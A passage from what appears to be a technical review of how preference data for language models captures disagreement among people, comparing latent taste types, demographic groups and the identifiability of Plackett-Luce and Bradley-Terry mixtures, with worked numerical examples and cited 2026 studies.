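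### Lasting tastes and unstable answers

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models, to estimate how widely individual tastes vary. In its statistical model, each user has a personal weight for each of 13 response features, such as length, tables and emoji, and these weights are normally distributed across users. The average user chooses a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the version without. The average user also likes emoji, but 46% of users dislike them. Only 9% prefer shorter responses.

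In simulations, a system chose from ten models' responses to each prompt. Its choice beat the best single model's response 65% of the time when it was given the user's tastes, and 54% of the time when it was given only the prompt. The kind of prompt noticeably changed how much users valued length, but how much they valued tables depended far more on the user than on the kind of prompt.

The model assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution, which would have hidden any distinct clusters of users, so these estimates do not show that tastes vary continuously. The votes are also not linked to users, so, as Fradkin and colleagues point out, some of the variation may come from one person wanting different things on different occasions.

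In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed up with people from 75 countries who had rated AI responses in 2023 and written a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned, and 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, since the statements were general and it is easy to agree with one's own words. Specific judgments were less stable. When participants rated four conversations and also ranked them, they ranked their highest-rated conversation first in only 68.8% of cases. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

 

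These results suggest that people have lasting tastes but apply them inconsistently. A Bradley-Terry model with a fixed position for each person can represent this, and so can a mixture. The results count against the stronger claim that preferences change too much for any fixed description.

The returning participants also talked to several models without knowing which was which. One had learned a profile of each participant from the 2023 ratings, representing it as a weighted blend of shared components, much as in PAL. Participants rated this model 5.78 points higher than a generic model on a 100-point scale. But a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.33 points higher than the generic one, so about three-quarters of the gain required no knowledge of the individual. Simulations by Fradkin and colleagues had suggested a much larger benefit, but in those simulations the system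 had full knowledge of each user's tastes. Kirk and colleagues had only two-year-old ratings and a small model with 8 billion parameters.

### Disagreement within demographic groups

HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is the largest of these studies to compare demographic groups. Its 23,404 participants, from the United States and Britain, each talked with two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties and adjusts each model's strength for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55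 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

Such shifts can occur even when people within each group often disagree. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer one model to another, and the two groups are the same size. The groups rank the two models in opposite orders, but 40% of the people in each group disagree with their own group's majority. Age then explains only 4% of the variance in individual choices. Small differences in strength can also move a model several places, because many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were statistically indistinguishable.

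Other work examines disagreement within groups. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier findings that differences between individual annotators often exceed those between demographic groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that group identity influences judgments, particularly on social topics, but does not uniformly predict how an individual will judge. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of a misogynistic comment that men and women rate for toxicity. On a scale where 0 means that ratings cluster around a single peak, polarization is 0.62 for all raters, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Gender accounts for most of the split, but the men remain noticeably divided.

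*Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses entropy to measure the remaining disagreement. Its score is 1 if grouping the annotators removes all disagreement about an item and 0 if it removes none. In the example with two age groups, the score would be 0.03. On DICES, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, the score rose as the researchers added richer social and cultural descriptions of the annotators. Part of such a rise is automatic. Finer groups have fewer members, and there can be no disagreement within a group of one, so even meaningless labels would raise the score.

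Demographics also did little to help models serve individuals. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated models 52 on average when the models' instructions described only the participant's demographics. The rating was 59 when the instructions also summarised the participant's past preferences, and 65 for the model with learned profiles. Some of the difference reflects length, because the models with written instructions gave shorter responses and participants tended to prefer longer ones.

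### What types and groups are still good for

The usual defence of latent types is that they approximate continuous variation, and they can do this well. For example, Fradkin and colleagues estimated a normal distribution for people's taste for tables. Suppose two types of equal size replace it, one that chooses a response with a table 72% of the time and one that does so 35% of the time. People then choose the table 53.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% under the normal distribution, and give the same answer twice 57.0% of the time, compared with 56.1%. Fradkin and colleagues use a similar approximation when their simulated system learns how much a user cares about accuracy, choosing from a finite set of types instead of a continuous range.

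The approximation gets worse as the number of separate tastes grows. If tastes for 13 features vary independently, as Fradkin and colleagues assume, splitting each taste in two produces 8,192 types. A model that gives each person an individual position needs only 13 numbers per person. The case for a few types is therefore strongest when tastes are correlated, for example when people who like tables also tend to like long answers and headings.

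The bound from pairwise calibration supports a different defence of types. A Bradley-Terry type with very large reward gaps behaves almost like a deterministic function, so a mixture can match pair shares at least about as well as an ensemble of the same size. A few types can therefore approximate the pair shares of any population of people with firm rankings, even if tastes vary continuously across that population. This helps a developer who wants to reproduce the overall split, but it does not make the types accurate descriptions of individuals.

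Types are also easier to interpret than individual positions, but a good fit does not show that they are real. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend checking whether a fitted component reappears in new samples, predicts answers to new questions, and adds information beyond a few simple facts about the person. If a developer gives the component a label such as "values brevity", Wu and Bodhwani also want people to confirm that the label fits.

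Groups need a different defence from latent types, because an age band can't be chosen for how well it fits the data. Members of a latent type all share one preference model, so disagreement among them is a problem, but a group-level distribution can include disagreement. Older people are counted separately because a system might serve them badly, and that concern applies whether or not they agree with one another.

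Wu and Bodhwani give an example of an error that only a comparison by group can reveal. Two groups of equal size choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two figures. The model's overall share is still correct at 50%, and pairwise calibration on the whole population would not detect the error either. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible when used to define and audit a population, and least defensible when used to claim that a group has one characteristic view.

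Even this use of groups requires enough data in each group. Dividing the HUMAINE participants by country, age, ethnicity and politics together would give 96 groups, each with an average of about 240 people to compare 378 pairs of models. Petrova and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics are additive, which lets every participant contribute to several estimates. However, this assumption prevents their model from detecting a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

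## One population represented both ways

A mixture and a group-level distribution are both weighted averages, so their formulas look nearly the same. Xiao and colleagues point out that a mixture also assumes something about how the rankings arose, while group preference matching does not. The two also differ in ways that affect what a developer can do with them.

### Same form, different meaning

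A mixture averages the types' models of choice. Each model gives a probability to every ranking, so it also determines how annotators of that type choose from any smaller set of responses. A group-level distribution averages the groups' distributions, which give only how often each response should appear. The difference is easy to miss with a single Plackett-Luce type, because its distribution over responses is enough to recover the model, but the average of two such distributions is not enough to recover the two models.

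In a mixture, each annotator has one type, but the analyst knows only the probability of each type and updates it with every new choice the annotator makes. In a partition, a rule puts each voter in exactly one group. If the rule is based on age, the voter's choices don't affect their group.

Some models fit neither description. *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (2015), which analyses preferences over public policies, lets a person draw on several subgroups within one ranking. Suppose someone belongs half to the A-leaning type and half to the C-leaning type, and so doesn't fit into any single group of a partition by type. If one type governs the whole ranking, the chance of the order A, B, C is 0.24. If the person draws a type afresh for each place in the ranking, the chance is 0.19, because the second choice may come from a different type than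 the first.

Mixing weights are estimates, whereas group weights are counts of people. A developer may deliberately depart from the counts for fairness, but changing a mixture's estimated weights would only make it predict the population's choices less well.

Finally, a mixture and an average over groups face different objections. A mixture is wrong if it predicts badly. The two-type mixture implies that 25 of every 70 annotators choose A over both B and C, and if 35 of every 70 did so in a large sample, the analyst would have to change the model. An average over groups makes no such prediction, so a critic has to argue that the division is unjustified, that the weights are unfair, or that a group's distribution doesn't match what its members want. Only the last objection depends on data, and it becomes important when a developer fits a model to each group instead of counting its members'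 answers.

### Four ways to group the two-type population

In the two-type population, 60% of annotators give A, B and C strengths 6, 3 and 1, and the other 40% give them strengths 1, 3 and 6. The table shows the group-level distributions that result from four ways of dividing these annotators, counting "everyone together" as a partition with one group:

| Groups | Each group's distribution | A | B | C |
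|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two types | Plackett-Luce strengths, rescaled | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| By first choice | The group's favourite, always | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Two age groups | One Bradley-Terry fit per group | 0.369 | 0.359 | 0.272 |
| Everyone together | One Bradley-Terry fit | 0.363 | 0.369 | 0.268 |

If the developer knew each annotator's type and made each type a group, the groups' distributions over A, B and C would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Weighting them by size gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 for A, and 0.30 each for B and C. These equal the mixture's first-choice shares, as they must when every group follows a Plackett-Luce model.

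This grouping requires each person to have a lasting type. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) generalises the Plackett-Luce mixture so that each user is a mixture and the population is a distribution over such mixtures, which may also vary by prompt. In the extreme case, every annotator is A-leaning on 60% of occasions and C-leaning on the rest. The first-choice shares are still 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, but the annotators are all alike, so they cannot be sorted into A-leaning and C-leaning groups.

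Grouping by first choice, as Kim and colleagues do, leads to the same distribution by another route, since the average is just the groups' sizes. The groups' members come from both types:

| Group | Share of population | A-leaning part | C-leaning part | A-leaning share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A first | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Ranks B first | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Ranks C first | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

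There are three groups but only two types. Neither type likes B best, so the group that ranks B first consists of A-leaning and C-leaning annotators who happened to pick B. An annotator of either type who ranks the responses again will name the same favourite with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so more than half the annotators would change groups without any change in their tastes. In a large population, the group sizes and the target would stay the same. This instability does no harm if the groups serve only to calculate the target, but it would be a mistake to describe them as communities with lasting interests.

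### One model for a mixed group

Now suppose that half the annotators are younger and half are older, and that 80% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones are A-leaning. Overall, 60% are A-leaning, as before. The developer collects comparisons, fits one Bradley-Terry model to each age group, and rescales the fitted strengths into a distribution:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, fitted | 0.471 | 0.348 | 0.181 |
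| Younger, true first choices | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Older, fitted | 0.268 | 0.369 | 0.363 |
| Older, true first choices | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

Both fits overstate B's first-choice share. The fit for older annotators even ranks B first, although C is their most common first choice. The average of the two fits puts A only one point ahead of B, while A's true lead in first-choice share is ten points.

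The cause is the same as with a single model for everyone. Each age group contains both types, so no Bradley-Terry model fits it exactly. An exact fit for the younger annotators would require the odds of A over C to be 2.8, but they are 2.5. The older group has the same mix of types as the whole population with the roles of A and C reversed, so its fitted distribution is the population's in reverse order.

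Neither age group would qualify for group preference matching, which requires an exact fit. In practice, a developer might not notice the problem, because both fits predict every pair share in their group to within one percentage point. The combined distribution still gives B about six percentage points too many.

Fitting one model per age group instead of one for everyone reduces B's excess from 0.069 to 0.059, or by about 15%. A division helps more when it separates the types better. If all the younger annotators were A-leaning and only 20% of the older ones were, the average would be 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and the excess would fall to 0.024. If both age groups were 60% A-leaning, the two fits would be identical to the single model.

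The problem comes from fitting a model meant for a single type to a mixed group, not from dividing people by age. If the developer counted first choices in each age group instead of fitting a model, the average would again be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

### What each representation keeps and loses

The mixture and the first two groupings agree on the first-choice shares, but the mixture contains more information. In particular, it can use one choice to predict another. Before seeing any choices, it gives an annotator a 50% chance of choosing A over B. If the annotator has already chosen A over C, the probability of the A-leaning type is 0.9, and the prediction for A over B becomes

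0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.625

If the annotator instead chose C over A, the prediction falls to 0.333. The same calculation works for a person who joins after the model is fitted, as long as they come from the population the mixture describes.

A group-level distribution of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 cannot do this, and does not even determine how often the population prefers one response to another. Imagine a population with only one type, whose strengths are 4, 3 and 3. It has the same first-choice shares as the two-type population but different pair shares:

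| Choice | One type (4, 3, 3) | Two-type population |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| A over C | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| B over C | 0.500 | 0.583 |

This affects the modified loss that Xiao and colleagues propose, which replaces the observed pair shares with the ratios in the first column. A reward model trained on it would predict that 57% of annotators choose A over B, when they split evenly. That is acceptable if the reward model is used only to supply the target for training. But a developer who later used it to predict annotators' judgments would get biased predictions.

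The developer can keep more information by recording more than each group's favourite. Among the annotators who rank A first, 70.8% prefer B to C. Everyone who ranks B first also prefers B to C, and nobody who ranks C first does. The share of the whole population that prefers B to C is therefore 0.4 × 0.708 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.583, which is correct. Averaging the groups' pair shares preserves the pairwise information that the distribution over responses leaves out.

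The group-level distribution gives the developer a target. Once the developer has settled on the groups, their weights and each group's distribution, the formula determines how often the trained system should give each response. A fitted mixture describes the disagreement but doesn't determine how the system should respond to it. The developer could use the mixture's first-choice shares as the target, but could also use the same two types to favour whichever type is worse off, or to give each user the response that suits the user's probable type.

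### Types within known groups

A developer who knows the annotators' ages does not have to choose between types and age groups. The simplest combination keeps the same types for everyone but lets the mixing weights depend on the group g:

P(ranking, given g) = sum over types k of α_k(g) × P_k(ranking)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for younger annotators and 0.4 and 0.6 for older ones, the model gives first-choice shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the younger group and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 for the older group. Averaging these shares, weighted by group size, gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so aggregating by age group now produces the correct target.

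The group label and the annotator's own choices both count as evidence about the type:

| Evidence from choices | Younger: probability of A-leaning | Older: probability of A-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Chose A over C | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Chose C over A | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The age label matters most when the developer knows little else about the person. A single comparison between A and C outweighs it, so an older annotator who chose A is more likely to be A-leaning than a younger one who chose C. The label matters less as the person makes more choices, which seems right because the system should respond to what people want rather than to their age.

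This is the idea behind the election model in which Gormley and Murphy let the weights depend on voters' characteristics. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) applies it to data from the 1997 Irish presidential election. Without voter characteristics, BIC selected a mixture with three blocs and a score of 8,513. When the weights could depend on age and satisfaction with the government, it selected four blocs, with a lower score of 8,491. By the usual rules of thumb, a gap of 22 is strong evidence for the larger model. The characteristics changed the number of blocs selected as well as helping to explain who belonged to them, so an analyst who adds labels should expect the types themselves to change.

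MiCRo would have the same form if its router received demographics or a user's interaction history as context. Shen and colleagues suggest such inputs, but their main experiments used descriptions of evaluation criteria, so the results do not show how well demographics would work.

A more flexible option is to fit a separate mixture in each group, with its own types. This can find a taste that exists only among older annotators, which shared types might blur, but it needs more data. In the example, two separate mixtures have ten unknowns, five for each age group, and each mixture is fitted to only half of the annotators. Shared types with separate weights have six unknowns, and everyone's choices help to estimate the strengths. Intermediate models let a person's characteristics shift the strengths within each type as well as the weights.

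### One model per bloc, and groups that overlap

Voting researchers sometimes treat a known group as if it were a type. In *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives*, Laird, Malmskog and colleagues (2026) examined how Colorado's parties would fare if voters ranked candidates in districts with several seats. Colorado voters had not cast such ballots, so the researchers simulated them from the results of the 2022 attorney general race.

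The software they used divides voters into disjoint blocs, for instance by party, and gives each bloc its own ballot model. In one version, a candidate's strength is the bloc's overall support for the candidate's party multiplied by the candidate's share of that support. Suppose a bloc gives 90% of its support to its own party, split 2 to 1 between the party's two candidates, and 10% to the other party's only candidate. The strengths are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as for the A-leaning type. The software uses these strengths to fill in each ballot by the Plackett-Luce rule.

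The researchers also describe a benchmark for how many seats a party should win, which comes from earlier work on the same software:

expected seat share of party A = (share of voters in bloc A) × (bloc A's support for party A) + (share in bloc B) × (bloc B's support for party A)

If bloc A has 60% of the voters and gives party A 90% of its support, and bloc B has the other 40% and gives party A 20%, party A should win about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the seats. This calculation uses a distribution over parties for each bloc, a rule for who belongs to which bloc, and weights found by counting each bloc's voters. The ballots, though, formally come from a mixture of Plackett-Luce models whose types are labeled.

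The combination is convenient but carries the same risk as the age groups. If one party's voters contain two factions with opposite favourites, a single set of strengths for the whole bloc will give the wrong mix of ballots. This would not affect the benchmark for seats, which depends only on support for each party. But the simulated contest between candidates of the same party could be inaccurate, and the factions cannot be identified from the returns of an attorney general election, where each voter chose one candidate.

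*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes weaker assumptions about the people in a group. The groups are known in advance, but each member has individual, unobserved utilities and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model based on them. Groups may also overlap, so a user can count both as an older person and as a resident of a certain country. Each group's problem therefore can't be solved separately, because a user in several groups can receive only one distribution over responses. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would make the groups disjoint, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, many with hardly any data. The paper's algorithm instead uses a single comparison per user to learn one policy that depends on all of a user's memberships.

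Their guarantee is stronger for groups that resemble types. For each group, the possible loss grows with the gap between the average utility members would get if each received a personal favourite and the average they would get from the best distribution that is the same for all of them. In the example, if rewards are treated as utilities and rescaled so that each type's favourite is worth 1 and its least-liked response 0, B is worth 0.61 to both types. The gap is then zero for a group that consists of one type, 0.20 for the younger annotators, who do best as a group if everyone gets A, and 0.39 for the older ones, whose best common response is B. With unlimited data, the policy's average utility could fall short of that of the group's best common distribution by at most a quarter of the gap, which is 0.05 for the younger group and 0.10 for the older.

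In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per respondent and measured the results on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best common distribution was worth 1.08 times as much as their policy and 1.28 times as much as a method that gives everyone the same distribution. The algorithm never estimates types or assigns anyone to them. It benefits from groups whose members want the same thing and still gives a weaker guarantee for other groups.

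## Whether the types can be recovered from the data

A developer can use a mixture to predict one choice from another, or to learn about a minority, only if the fitted types are the right ones. A good fit does not guarantee this, because a different set of types may fit just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different sets of parameters never give the data the same probabilities, not counting sets that differ only in how the types are numbered. This definition already assumes unlimited data, so adding annotators cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

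Single comparisons do not determine the types in the two-type population. A quite different pair of types gives the same results:

| | Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True types | 60% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| | 40% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Alternative types | 50% | 5.51 | 2.75 | 1.74 |
| | 50% | 2.17 | 4.33 | 3.50 |

Under both descriptions, annotators choose A over B 50.0% of the time, A over C 57.1% and B over C 58.3%. But in the true population, 40% of annotators belong to a type that likes C best, while in the alternative, no type likes C best and half the annotators lean towards B. The developer is trying to estimate five unknowns (two free strengths for each type and one mixing weight) from these three percentages. Adding annotators would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't provide a fourth.

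### Full rankings

Rankings contain more information. In the true population, 28.3% of annotators rank the responses in the order A, B, C, compared with 22.9% in the alternative. No other pair of types reproduces all six ranking frequencies of the two-type population.

Other populations with two types and three responses do have a twin. Here are two of them:

| | Share of annotators | A | B | C |
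|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| | 30% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Second population | 80% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| | 20% | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In both populations, each of the two rankings with A first has a probability of 26.0%, each with A second 14.7%, and each with A last 9.3%. But every type in the first population likes A best, while a fifth of the annotators in the second belong to a type that likes A least. A developer who wants to know whether A puts off a minority therefore can't find out by collecting more rankings of these responses.

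Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of K Plackett-Luce types is not identifiable when there are 2K − 1 or fewer responses to rank. They reduce the question to the rank of a matrix in which each column represents a Plackett-Luce model. The column lists the probability of every ranking, so it has six entries for three responses and 24 for four. A mixture is a weighted average of such columns. If two different mixtures of K types give the same average, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2K columns that equals zero, so the columns are linearly dependent. Therefore, if any 2K different Plackett-Luce columns are always independent (the matrix has rank 2K), K types are identifiable.

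For the negative result, Zhao and colleagues construct dependent columns by letting the types differ only in the strength of A and making all the other responses equally strong. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's position, so each column reduces to as many numbers as there are responses. With 2K − 1 responses, any 2K such columns must be dependent. K of the terms must also be positive and K negative, so that each side has K types. Zhao and colleagues give explicit weights whose signs alternate when the types are ordered by A's strength. The two populations above use this construction, with A's share of the total strength at 0.2 and 0.6 for the types in one population and 0.4 and 0.8 for those in the other.

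Two types are always identifiable with four or more responses. In the main case of the proof, if four columns were dependent, four different values of A's strength would all be roots of one polynomial of degree three, which is impossible because such a polynomial has at most three roots. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2K responses are also enough for K types when K is greater than two.

Identifiable types can still be hard to estimate. Suppose there are four responses and the types again differ only in A's share of the total strength. In one population the share is 0.4 for 72% of annotators and 0.8 for the rest, and in another it is 0.6 for 78% and 0.2 for the rest. Annotators in both populations rank A first 51.2% of the time and second 26.4% of the time. Their rankings differ only in how often A comes third (15.1% against 13.3%) and last (7.3% against 9.1%). An analyst who knew the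 population was one of these two would still need about 1,250 complete rankings to have an 80% chance of telling which.

With more types, Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker property. A mixture is generically identifiable if the parameters that have a twin form a set of measure zero, so that parameters drawn at random would almost never be among them. For six or more responses, this holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, where m is the number of responses, the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial:

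| Responses | Not identifiable from | Generically identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 types | not covered |
| 6 | 4 types | 2 types |
| 8 | 5 types | 6 types |
| 10 | 6 types | 24 types |
| 12 | 7 types | 120 types |

The two columns overlap when there are eight or more responses. With five types and eight responses, for example, some parameter values have twins, but almost all have none.

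The proof splits the responses into three sets, which for eight responses have three, three and two members. Once the type is known, an annotator's order within one set is independent of the order within the others, because the alarms that generate the ranking ring independently. One ranking therefore provides three independent clues to the same type, with 6, 6 and 2 possible values. An earlier theorem by Allman and colleagues guarantees that almost all mixtures of this kind have only one decomposition if

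min(K, 6) + min(K, 6) + min(K, 2) ≥ 2K + 2

This is true for two to six types and false for seven.

### The Irish voting blocs

Gormley and Murphy's mixture for the 1997 exit poll had four blocs and five candidates. With five candidates, a mixture of three or more types is not identifiable, and the generic identifiability result applies only to six or more candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs, with different shares, might therefore have exactly the same likelihood. They want analysts who interpret blocs to justify treating them as unique.

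This is a gap in the argument for the blocs, not evidence against them. The theorem implies only that some mixtures of four types give the same ranking probabilities as a different mixture. The examples in the proof are electorates in which every bloc is indifferent between four of the five candidates, whereas the fitted blocs had strong and varied preferences. A mixture with four blocs also has only 19 unknowns, compared with 120 possible rankings of five candidates, but such a count can only rule out identifiability, not prove it. An analyst could rerun the fit from many starting points and look for different blocs with the same likelihood. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a proper check can be computationally hard.

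Identifiability is less certain for the fifteen components from Dublin West. With nine candidates, the generic result covers at most six types, and it does not cover Benter's variant of the Plackett-Luce model, which that mixture used. The two types of car customers in Mollica and Tardella's analysis are identifiable, because the customers ranked six features and two types require at least four. It was uncertain, however, whether a second type of customer existed at all.

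### Single comparisons

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons, and often only the pooled share of annotators who prefer each response. Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple example of what such data can hide. Let an annotator's reward for a response be b · x, where x is a list of the response's features and b a list of how much the annotator values each one. Suppose half the annotators have preferences b and the other half −b. For two responses whose features differ by d, the share who choose the first is

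½ × σ(b · d) + ½ × σ(−b · d) = ½

because σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to 1. The result is 50% on every pair, whatever b is. Two camps with violently opposed views, two camps with mild differences and a crowd of people tossing coins all produce the same data.

The two-type population is close to this case. The exact opposite of strengths 6, 3 and 1 is 1, 2 and 6, and the smaller type has strengths 1, 3 and 6.

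This seems to conflict with *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from pair shares alone if there are at least five responses. The problem had been open for years because the methods that work for rankings need several choices from the same annotator.

A count of unknowns explains the number five. With n responses, two types have 2(n − 1) free strengths and one mixing weight, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

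| Responses | Unknowns | Pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With two types, there are enough equations only when there are at least five responses. The same count gives a minimum of 2K + 1 responses for K types, which is seven for three types and nine for four. Zhang and colleagues proved their result only for two types.

The proof must also show that the solution is unique, because having enough equations does not guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the pair shares as a system of polynomial equations. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the number of solutions is the same for all parameters outside a set of measure zero, so checking one case can settle almost all of them. They chose strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with a weight of 0.3 on the first, and used a computer algebra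 program to count the solutions. There were two, which are the same two types in either order. Each further response adds equations that are linear in its two new strengths, so the result extends from five responses to any larger number.

The two results are compatible for two reasons. The first is that a generic result allows exceptions, and the opposed camps are one. The camps must be exactly equal in size and exact mirror images of each other, and a slight change in either respect would remove the exception. Zhang and colleagues give another exception, in which two different populations both split evenly on every pair. I illustrate their pattern here with three responses and strengths I chose myself. In the first population, half the annotators give A, B and C strengths of 4, 4 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 1 and 4. In the second, half give them 16, 1 and 4, and the other half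 give them 1, 16 and 4.

 In the first population the same people like A and B, while in the second the people who like A dislike B.

The second reason is that Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of tastes. Without a limit on the number of types, the types often cannot be identified. Two annotators with opposite rewards together add one expected vote to each side of any pair, so replacing them with two other annotators whose rewards are opposite leaves the expected vote shares for every pair unchanged. A population whose tastes follow a bell curve contains many annotators with opposite rewards. This is why Halpern and colleagues aim only for pairwise calibration.

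The positive result is of limited use to a developer. With five responses there are ten pair shares and nine unknowns, which leaves only one degree of freedom for testing whether two types are enough. A population near one of the exceptions is identifiable in principle but may require a very large sample. Preference datasets for language models often have only one or two pairs of responses for each prompt. Recovering the types then requires the further assumption that their rewards follow a common pattern across prompts.

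### Choices among three responses

Asking annotators to pick a favourite from three responses can distinguish populations that give the same results in pairwise comparisons. In both of Zhang and colleagues' populations, every pair splits evenly, but annotators choose C from the full set 39% of the time if the same people like A and B, and 19% of the time if different people do.

The shape of the logistic function explains the difference. Near zero,

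σ(t) = 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48 + …

and all the later powers are odd too. Averaged over a population, pair shares therefore depend on the mean of the annotators' tastes and on other odd moments, but not on the variance. The variance is what measures disagreement. If two of three responses have reward 0 and the third has reward t, the chance of choosing the third is

e^t / (e^t + 2) = 1/3 + 2t/9 + t²/27 − …

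The term in t² makes the variance visible.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem on this point, which Fox and colleagues published in econometrics in 2012. It applies when rewards are linear in known features, and one choice from each annotator is enough. Given unlimited annotators, the whole distribution of tastes is identifiable under four conditions:

- Each choice is from at least three responses.
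- The features of the responses vary over an open set that includes the point where all features are zero.
- An annotator's tastes are independent of the features of the responses that the annotator sees.
- The moments of the distribution of tastes are finite and do not grow too fast. With m_l as the average of the l-th power of the length of b, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite (the Carleman condition).

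The last condition ensures that the moments determine the distribution, and normal and uniform distributions satisfy it. The second condition is harder to meet with text because a developer cannot vary helpfulness, tone and length independently by small amounts. The third fails when people write their own prompts. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension to nonlinear rewards open.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of exactly two types is generically identifiable without features, from choices among three responses, when there are at least four responses in total. The parameter count is again consistent with the result, since four responses form four triples with two free shares each, giving eight shares for seven unknowns.

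The weak point of both results is that they rely on Luce's assumption within each type. When every pair splits evenly but 39% choose C from the full set, the mixture model accounts for the excess over one third with two types. Identical annotators who see A and B as near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses, could produce the same figures. With one choice per person, choices among three options can show that the population departs from a single Plackett-Luce model, but not that differences between people are the cause.

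### Several answers from each annotator

Repeated choices by the same person help distinguish annotators with lasting types from annotators who all share the same preferences but choose inconsistently, because those with lasting types repeat their answers more often.

A small number of types can be identified from a few answers per person. Suppose every annotator makes the same three comparisons, on separate prompts. There are eight possible sets of answers, which give seven free frequencies. A mixture of two types also has seven unknowns, which are three choice probabilities for each type and one mixing weight. The theorem of Allman and colleagues applies here as well. Each of the three answers has two possible values, and the theorem's condition is met because 2 + 2 + 2 equals 2K + 2 for K = 2. Two types are therefore generically identifiable, without the Bradley-Terry formula or any other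 assumption about how choices depend on rewards. With six comparisons, grouped into three sets of two, the same condition allows up to five types. An annotator's answers must still be independent given the type.

A full ranking has a similar advantage, because all its parts come from one person. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is why methods for mixtures of rankings do not carry over to isolated comparisons.

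With enough answers from each annotator, a developer can recover each person's tastes separately, without using types. If someone chooses the first response in a pair with probability p, then log(p/(1 − p)) = b · d, where b is the person's tastes and d is the difference between the two responses' features. These linear equations have a unique solution for b if the comparisons include as many linearly independent feature differences as there are features. With thirteen features, each person would need to answer at least thirteen different comparisons, each repeated often enough to estimate p. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large reward models, which have very many features.

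### An experiment with opposed personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated annotators with three personalities. Each annotator made a single choice from either two or three phrases. The phrases came from a set of 990, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of the five standard personality traits. For example, "Act wild and crazy" scores +1 on extraversion. The first personality, with 30% of the annotators, valued openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism. The second, also with 30%, had the opposite preferences. The third, with 40%, valued conscientiousness and agreeableness.

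With comparisons, the first two personalities cancel out and only the third leaves a trace in the pair shares. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, using whichever trained policy suited each personality best:

| Method | First | Second (opposite) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Clusters, two options | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
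| Clusters, three options | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with the true personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

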